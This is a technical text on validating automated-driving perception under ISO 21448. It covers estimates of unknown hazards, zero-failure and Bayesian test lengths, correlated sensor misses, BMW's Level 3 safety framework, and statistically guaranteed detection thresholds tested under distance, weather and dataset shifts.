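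Developers cannot list every condition that triggers a limitation, so ISO 21448 requires them to evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. That risk depends on how often the scenarios occur and how much harm they do. Thousands of very rare conditions may together pose less risk than a single common one that the developers overlooked.

The rate of new discoveries gives some idea of how much is still missing. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate puts the probability that the next case will have a new cause at

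*P*(new) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of cases so far and *n*₁ is the number of causes that have appeared exactly once. If engineers have explained 200 incidents and ten of the causes appeared only once, about 5 per cent of future incidents should have a cause that is not on the list.

The estimate can be far too optimistic. In the lidar study, the experts named explanations for missed objects 90 times, and only one explanation, a divider on the road, came up just once, so the rule would give a probability of about 1 per cent. But the experts found no explanation for 29 of the 62 scenes, and the rule does not count those. It also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and its result changes if engineers split "night" into ten separate conditions.

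Engineers can partly avoid the problem by limiting the effects of missed detections instead of identifying their causes. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the 1.7-second limit on missed detections applies in glare, in darkness and in conditions nobody has identified. The limit still depends on the road's grip, and falls to about 1.2 seconds if a wet surface allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared. A second sensor can also make up for a miss whose cause is unknown, as long as the same condition does not affect both sensors. Engineers can again check this only for conditions they have thought of or encountered.

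## Measuring how often recognition fails

Engineers who know that a detector misses unlit cars must still measure how often it does so and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Proving a very low error rate directly can take more driving than any test fleet can manage. Engineers can reduce the driving required by testing each condition or sensor separately, but the results then depend on assumptions about how errors are related.

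### From an acceptance criterion to a performance target

An acceptance criterion limits the risk from the whole vehicle. To show that a vehicle meets it, engineers set a validation target, such as a distance the vehicle must drive without braking unnecessarily. They can also derive performance targets for individual elements, such as a detector. Patel and Jung point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it.

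In the earlier emergency-brake example, one false activation per 500,000 km was tolerable. If one in 200 of the detector's false objects lasts long enough, and lies close enough to the car's path, to trigger the brake, the detector can report at most one false object per 2,500 km. If a new tracker allows one in 100 to trigger the brake, the limit tightens to one per 5,000 km. A detector's performance target therefore applies only to the particular system in which it is used.

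Misses need a target too. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW approached this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. One of their examples, with illustrative numbers, concerns a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The tolerable probability that the system fails to respond is

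*p* = *r* / (*s c d*)

Here *r* is the tolerable rate of fatal crashes from this scenario, *s* is how often the scenario occurs, *c* is the probability of a collision if the system does not respond, and *d* is the probability that the collision is fatal. Suppose the tolerable rate is one fatal crash per billion hours, the car meets such a vehicle every 50 hours, every failure leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. The system can then fail in at most one of every two million encounters.

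In a Level 2 system the driver can still brake, which lowers *c*. If drivers prevented 99 of 100 collisions, the target failure rate would be one in 20,000 encounters. The target therefore depends heavily on how attentive drivers are.

### The zero-failure bound

The most direct test is to drive for a long time and count failures. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of having none in *t* hours is exp(−*λt*). Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence choose a test so long that a system at the limit would get through it without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

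exp(−*λt*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

To show a rate below one failure in ten million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 3.4 years to log those hours. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47 million hours.

The same rule applies to separate cases, such as encounters with stopped cars. To show that the failure probability is below *α*, engineers need

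*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*)

cases without a failure, or 299 cases for a limit of 1 per cent.

A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in ten million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the 30 million hours without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance.

Less strict targets are practical to test. Showing that a system meets a limit of one false activation per 500,000 km takes 1.5 million km of driving without one. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that may fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 hours. Road tests are still expensive, however. Betschinske and colleagues, funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed proposals for shortening them and found that none could fully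 replace driving on real roads.

### Confidence, probability and the choice of prior

In a test at 95 per cent confidence, a system that misses its target has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. People often take the figure to mean a 95 per cent probability that the system meets its target. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose only 20 of every 100 systems tested meet the target, and half of those pass. The other 80 are slightly over the limit, and 5 per cent of them pass by luck. Ten good systems and four bad ones therefore pass, so 29 per cent of the systems that pass do not meet the target.

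A proposed alternative is a Bayesian test, which updates a probability distribution over the unknown error rate much as a tracker updates its estimate of an object's position. The test uses a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *x* errors in *t* hours, *a* becomes *a* + *x* and *b* becomes *b* + *t*. The mean of the updated distribution, (*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*), is the estimate of the error rate.

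Jeffreys' prior (*a* = 0.5, *b* close to 0) is a common choice when nothing is known about the error rate. With this prior, 19.2 million error-free hours give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below one in ten million hours. With *a* = 1, the same result requires 30 million hours, as in the classical test. Jeffreys' prior requires almost 11 million fewer hours only because it gives more weight to low error rates, so developers should justify their prior before testing. Berk and colleagues also advise fixing the length of the test in advance, because stopping when the results look good would bias them.

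### Errors that come in runs

Both calculations assume independent errors and a constant error rate, and environment sensors meet neither condition. Berk and colleagues distinguish two causes of this by how long they last. Low sun or a burst of heavy rain lasts a few seconds and produces several errors in a row, while weather that lasts for hours changes the error rate.

For the short effects, they count runs of errors instead of single errors. The rate of runs with at least *j* errors is

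*λ*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ₋₁ × *P*(another error after *j* − 1 in a row)

If ten runs of errors start every hour and each error has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, about four runs an hour last for at least five images. Engineers can choose the run length that would affect braking and apply the test to runs of that length, which are usually far enough apart to count as independent.

For the longer effects, they recommend driving in the same mix of weather customers will meet. Their example assumes 65 per cent sun, 15 per cent rain, 15 per cent cloud and 5 per cent snow, so a test of 19.2 million hours would include 960,000 hours in snow. A test with no errors limits only the average error rate across that mix. If no errors occur in those snow hours, the zero-failure bound rules out a rate in snow above one error in 320,000 hours, about 31 times the target for all weather together.

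### Adding up misses by condition

The overall miss rate is the miss rate in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs:

*P*(miss) = Σ *P*(condition) × *P*(miss | condition)

The table applies this to an imaginary detector and the stopped cars it encounters.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the total | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 40% |
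| Dry night | 4% | 1% | 0.040% | 17% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 10% | 0.100% | 43% |
| All | 100% | | 0.235% | 100% |

Rainy nights make up one encounter in a hundred but cause about 43 per cent of the misses. Their miss rate is also the least certain. If engineers record 10,000 encounters in their natural mix, about 100 will be on rainy nights, with perhaps ten misses. The true miss rate on rainy nights could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent, which puts the overall miss rate between 0.18 and 0.31 per cent. Recording extra encounters on rainy nights would narrow this range, as long as the engineers still give rainy nights a weight of 1 per cent when they calculate the overall rate.

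The overall miss rate also depends on where the car is driven. In a region where rainy nights make up 3 per cent of encounters and clear days 93 per cent, the same detector would miss 0.433 per cent of stopped cars, nearly twice the earlier figure.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this calculation into a method for updating estimates with data from cars on the road. The detector can run in "shadow mode", in which its output does not affect the car. The method keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation, such as rain at night with little wind, and gives each estimate an uncertainty of

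*u* = *W* / (*n* + *W*)

where *n* is the number of observations and *W* is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. After 98 observations the uncertainty is 0.02, and after eight it is 0.2. Weighting the situations by frequency then gives an overall estimate. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a driving dataset, and found that a single overall failure rate hid both situations with poor performance and situations with too few data.

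The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation. A situation defined only as "night" would average over lit and unlit cars and hide how often the system misses unlit ones. Splitting situations further solves this but leaves less data for each one. The method also combines conditions as if they were independent. If 10 per cent of driving is in the dark and 10 per cent is in rain, the estimated share for rainy nights is 1 per cent, but the true share would be 2 per cent if rain were twice as common at night as on average.

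Abbaspour and colleagues recommend dividing validation scenarios in a similar way, with a measurable target for each class. Separate targets stop a developer from meeting an overall target by doing very well on clear days.

### Two sensors with a shared cause

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one stopped car in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the obstacle. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car once in a million encounters. If 5 per cent of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the joint miss rate is

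0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about one in 20,000, which is some 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the first term. Removing every independent miss of both sensors would hardly change the result, whereas halving the shared misses would nearly halve it.

Sensors can fail together even without any direct link between them. If two sensors both have the miss rates in the table above, and their misses are independent within each condition, multiplying their overall rates of 0.235 per cent each gives one joint miss in about 181,000 encounters. Calculating each condition separately and combining the results gives one in about 9,500, because both sensors perform poorly on rainy nights, which account for 95 per cent of the joint misses.

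Different sensors can fail together for physical reasons. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and significantly increased safety violations. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background.

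Other causes lie in the software that combines the sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives two examples. Delayed data disrupt the matching of measurements in time, and a sensor that has shifted out of alignment puts objects in the wrong place even though every sensor seems healthy. These are usually faults, but they undermine redundancy in the same way as a shared performance limitation.

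The failure rate also depends on the rule for combining sensors. Braking only when both sensors detect the obstacle reduces false activations but increases misses. If each sensor independently misses one car in 1,000, the system will fail to trigger braking in about two of every 1,000 encounters.

### Three sensors that vote

A compromise is to use three sensors and accept what at least two of them report. Berk and colleagues calculated how much this could shorten testing. Their target for the whole system is again one error in ten million hours. The three sensors are identical and each measures 20 times a second. The system makes an error when at least two sensors make one in the same measurement.

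| Chance that a second sensor errs when one does | Error-free test hours needed for a sensor |
|---|---|
| No more than by coincidence | 40 |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 5,900 |
| Certain | 19.2 million |

If the sensors are independent, each may make an error every 20 hours, because two are very unlikely to err in the same twentieth of a second. Even very small correlations remove this advantage. For three sensors that each err once in ten million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher than under full independence. The system would still err far less often than its target allows, but the example shows that a calculated rate means little if nobody has measured the correlation.

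Berk and colleagues acknowledge that showing a low correlation will take further testing, but they don't say how much. In the middle row of the table, each sensor is allowed to err about once in 3,100 hours, so the three together produce about one error per 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, engineers need about 30,000 errors without a coincidence to show that fewer than one error in 10,000 coincides with another, which would take about 30 million hours. That much ordinary driving is impractical, so engineers have to look for shared errors where they are most likely, for example by testing all the sensors in glare or heavy rain, and argue from physics about the rest.

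Berk and colleagues calculate their results from assumed error rates, treat every kind of error alike, and use a simple vote in place of sensor fusion. They expect real fusion software to do better than voting, which would make their results conservative. But software that treats shared errors as independent evidence may not do better.

### BMW's framework and its criticism of the standards

Werling and colleagues rely on the same advantage of testing sensors separately. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. Because no misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove a rate of zero, they estimate each miss rate as

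(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and the misses are independent, it fails in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The smaller sample is enough only if the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters cannot confirm. Suppose some condition makes two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

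In the framework, engineers draw a Bayesian network for each dangerous scenario, linking conditions to sensor errors, braking, collisions and injuries. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. The engineers estimate each link using data from customers' cars, track tests and accidents, then simulate many random encounters.

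In the example of the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with a benchmark of 0.15 for human drivers across all scenarios. In the simulation, the car's speed contributed most to the risk, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane. The stated margin of error, about 19 per cent either way, covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running more simulations will not reveal whether the network lacks a link between two sensors.

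Werling and colleagues developed the framework because they found the existing standards inadequate for Level 3:

- ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, which no perception system allows. It also lets developers apply a lower ASIL to redundant channels only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself, and an imperfect sensor does not.
- ISO 21448 calls for breaking down a vehicle-level criterion into targets for components but is vague about how to do it. Keeping its documents consistent with those for ISO 26262 also takes extra work.
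- ISO/PAS 8800 starts from targets that someone has already derived, so it does not fill this gap.

They do not extend the criticism to driver assistance. At Levels 0 to 2, they argue, simple limits on steering and braking prevent the errors a driver could not handle, and the driver can most likely handle the rest. This is convincing for a car that drifts gently out of its lane while the driver's hands are on the wheel, but less so when the system does not detect a stopped car. Limiting the steering force does not help when the system fails to react, and the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia did not respond either.

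BMW used the framework to obtain approval for its system. The paper reports that the system is performing as expected in use but gives no figures, and BMW has an interest in the result.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Developers can also lower a detector's rate of false detections by rejecting detections that are uncertain. *Learn then Test* (2021) presents a statistical method for choosing the rejection threshold. Patel and Jung applied it to lidar detectors in October 2026, then checked whether the chosen threshold still worked in other conditions.

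Each detector is an ensemble of four networks that detect cars. Two measures describe how uncertain a detection is. Spatial uncertainty rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and existence uncertainty rises as their average confidence falls. The system accepts a detection if its uncertainty is no higher than a threshold. The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, calculated for each frame (one lidar scan) and averaged over frames. The researchers set limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent before computing any results, and added 5 and 10 per cent to explore what the method could show.

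Learn then Test checks a fixed list of thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each one, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of getting a result this good if the true share of wrong detections were over the limit. If the bound is at most 5 per cent, the threshold passes and the method tries the next, looser one. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. The fixed order prevents developers from trying many thresholds and picking one that did well by luck.

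The selected threshold then meets the limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, this holds for any model, however poor, and any data distribution. But the samples must be independent, and later data must come from the same distribution. A threshold chosen in clear weather is therefore not guaranteed to meet the limit in rain.

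### Moving the threshold to distant cars and rain

Patel and Jung tested this by taking a threshold chosen in one condition and using it unchanged in another. They calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. They called the target "applicable" there if the whole interval was within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval was above it, and "not determined" otherwise.

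The data came from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, with a separately trained detector for each. The researchers compared near detections with far ones, clear weather with rain, and the two datasets with each other. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the data.

Counting every frame as an independent sample gave a clear answer in 168 of 240 cases. At the 1 per cent limit, the only transfer that missed the target in all five divisions was applying a spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. Changes of distance missed it in some divisions, but changes of weather did not miss it in any. At the exploratory 10 per cent limit, moving a threshold from near to distant cars, or from clear weather to rain, missed the target in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty measures. Moving it in the opposite direction did not.

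The table shows what changed in four of these transfers. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Transfer | Uncertainty measure | Wrong share of all detections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
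| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

The AUROC did not fall in rain or between the datasets, so a developer who monitored only that score would not have noticed any change. The score does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Suppose a threshold accepts 80 per cent of correct detections and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 33 of every 100 detections are wrong, about 6 per cent of the accepted ones are wrong. If 76 of every 100 are wrong, about 28 per cent of the accepted ones are wrong, although the threshold separates correct from wrong detections equally well in both cases.

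Two other changes contributed. In rain, the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames, which raised the average per frame. Between the datasets, the uncertainty values shifted. The median for correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so the same threshold was stricter on nuScenes than on KITTI. The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so the experiment does not prove that rain caused the change.

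### Meeting the target by rejecting correct detections

When a transferred threshold did meet the 1 per cent limit, it accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the same condition did little better, with a median of at most 33 per cent. A third or more of all detections were wrong, and the correct and wrong detections overlapped, so a threshold could reach 1 per cent only by keeping the few detections on which the networks hardly disagreed.

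The limit is easier to meet because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. A threshold that rejects every detection therefore meets any limit. In some transfers from KITTI to nuScenes, almost no frame had an accepted detection, which is why the target was "applicable".

Each time a correct detection is rejected, the braking software gets no report of a real car. The system misses other cars before that step, because it reports a car only if at least three of its four networks find it. On nuScenes, its detections matched only 39.8 per cent of the cars that people had marked, many of which were far away or hidden. Keeping 29 per cent of those correct detections would leave about 12 per cent of the marked cars.

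Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that the system must detect and report to the planning software, measured by the same test in the same conditions. They also recommend reporting how many correct detections a threshold keeps whenever it meets its limit. If a threshold does not meet its limit in rain, the supplier can set a stricter one for rain, which requires a reliable rain sensor, or use a single threshold that passes in every condition. The car maker can instead restrict where the function works or add a check in the tracker.

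### Frames or recorded sequences

Frames are not independent, though all these results are calculated as if they were. A nuScenes sequence lasts about 20 seconds, with labelled frames half a second apart. If the detector mistakes a bush for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so 40 frames of the same bush are closer to one observation than to 40.

Patel and Jung repeated the analysis, treating each recorded sequence as one sample. Only five of the 240 results were then conclusive, all of them "applicable" at the 10 per cent limit. The data no longer showed that any transferred threshold met the 1 per cent limit, or that any broke it.

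Under the zero-failure bound, selecting a threshold at a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 299 independent samples without a wrong accepted detection. Testing the threshold requires another 368, because the test allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the target applicable. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require about ten times as many samples. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 sequences, 24 of them in daytime rain, and the KITTI set has 45.

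The frame-by-frame results are still useful as a warning, because the clearest violations appeared again when the researchers kept whole sequences together while dividing the data. Those violations were therefore not only due to nearly identical frames in both parts. The amount of independent evidence is uncertain and could be even smaller than the number of sequences suggests, because several nuScenes sequences can come from the same drive on the same day.

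The 667 sequences needed for a 1 per cent limit in rain would last less than four hours in total. The expense comes from recording them on many separate occasions and roads, so that they are independent, and from labelling them.

The measured percentages apply only to these detectors, which used one network design and were used only to detect cars. The nuScenes networks had also completed only about half their planned training. A production detector should have far fewer wrong detections and could keep more correct ones at the same limit. The number of samples required does not depend on the detector, so proving that a better one met the limit would require at least as many independent recordings.

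### What the test data have to contain

Even a sufficient number of independent samples supports a claim only if the samples resemble what the car will encounter. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues list what developers must show before relying on a test result in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. Developers must show that the test data represent real driving and can reveal the relevant weaknesses, that the measured score is related to the performance that matters, and that there are grounds for extending the result to unidentified causes of error.

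Their experiment shows how an average can hide a weakness. They trained a network to detect pedestrians and found internal features that responded mainly to the lower body. When they covered the lower half of the pedestrians in the test images, these features responded in 25 per cent of cases or fewer, down from over 80 per cent. They did not measure how many more pedestrians the network missed. Still, a test set in which nearly everyone's legs are visible could not reveal whether the network misses people standing behind parked cars.

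A failure-free test applies only to the software version that completed it, not to later updates. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from track tests so that they can run each new version on the same drives. These recordings are enough to measure detection but not everything that follows, because a car that braked earlier would have recorded different images from then on. Developers who keep adjusting a detector to the same recordings will eventually overfit it to them, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the data reserved for the final test.
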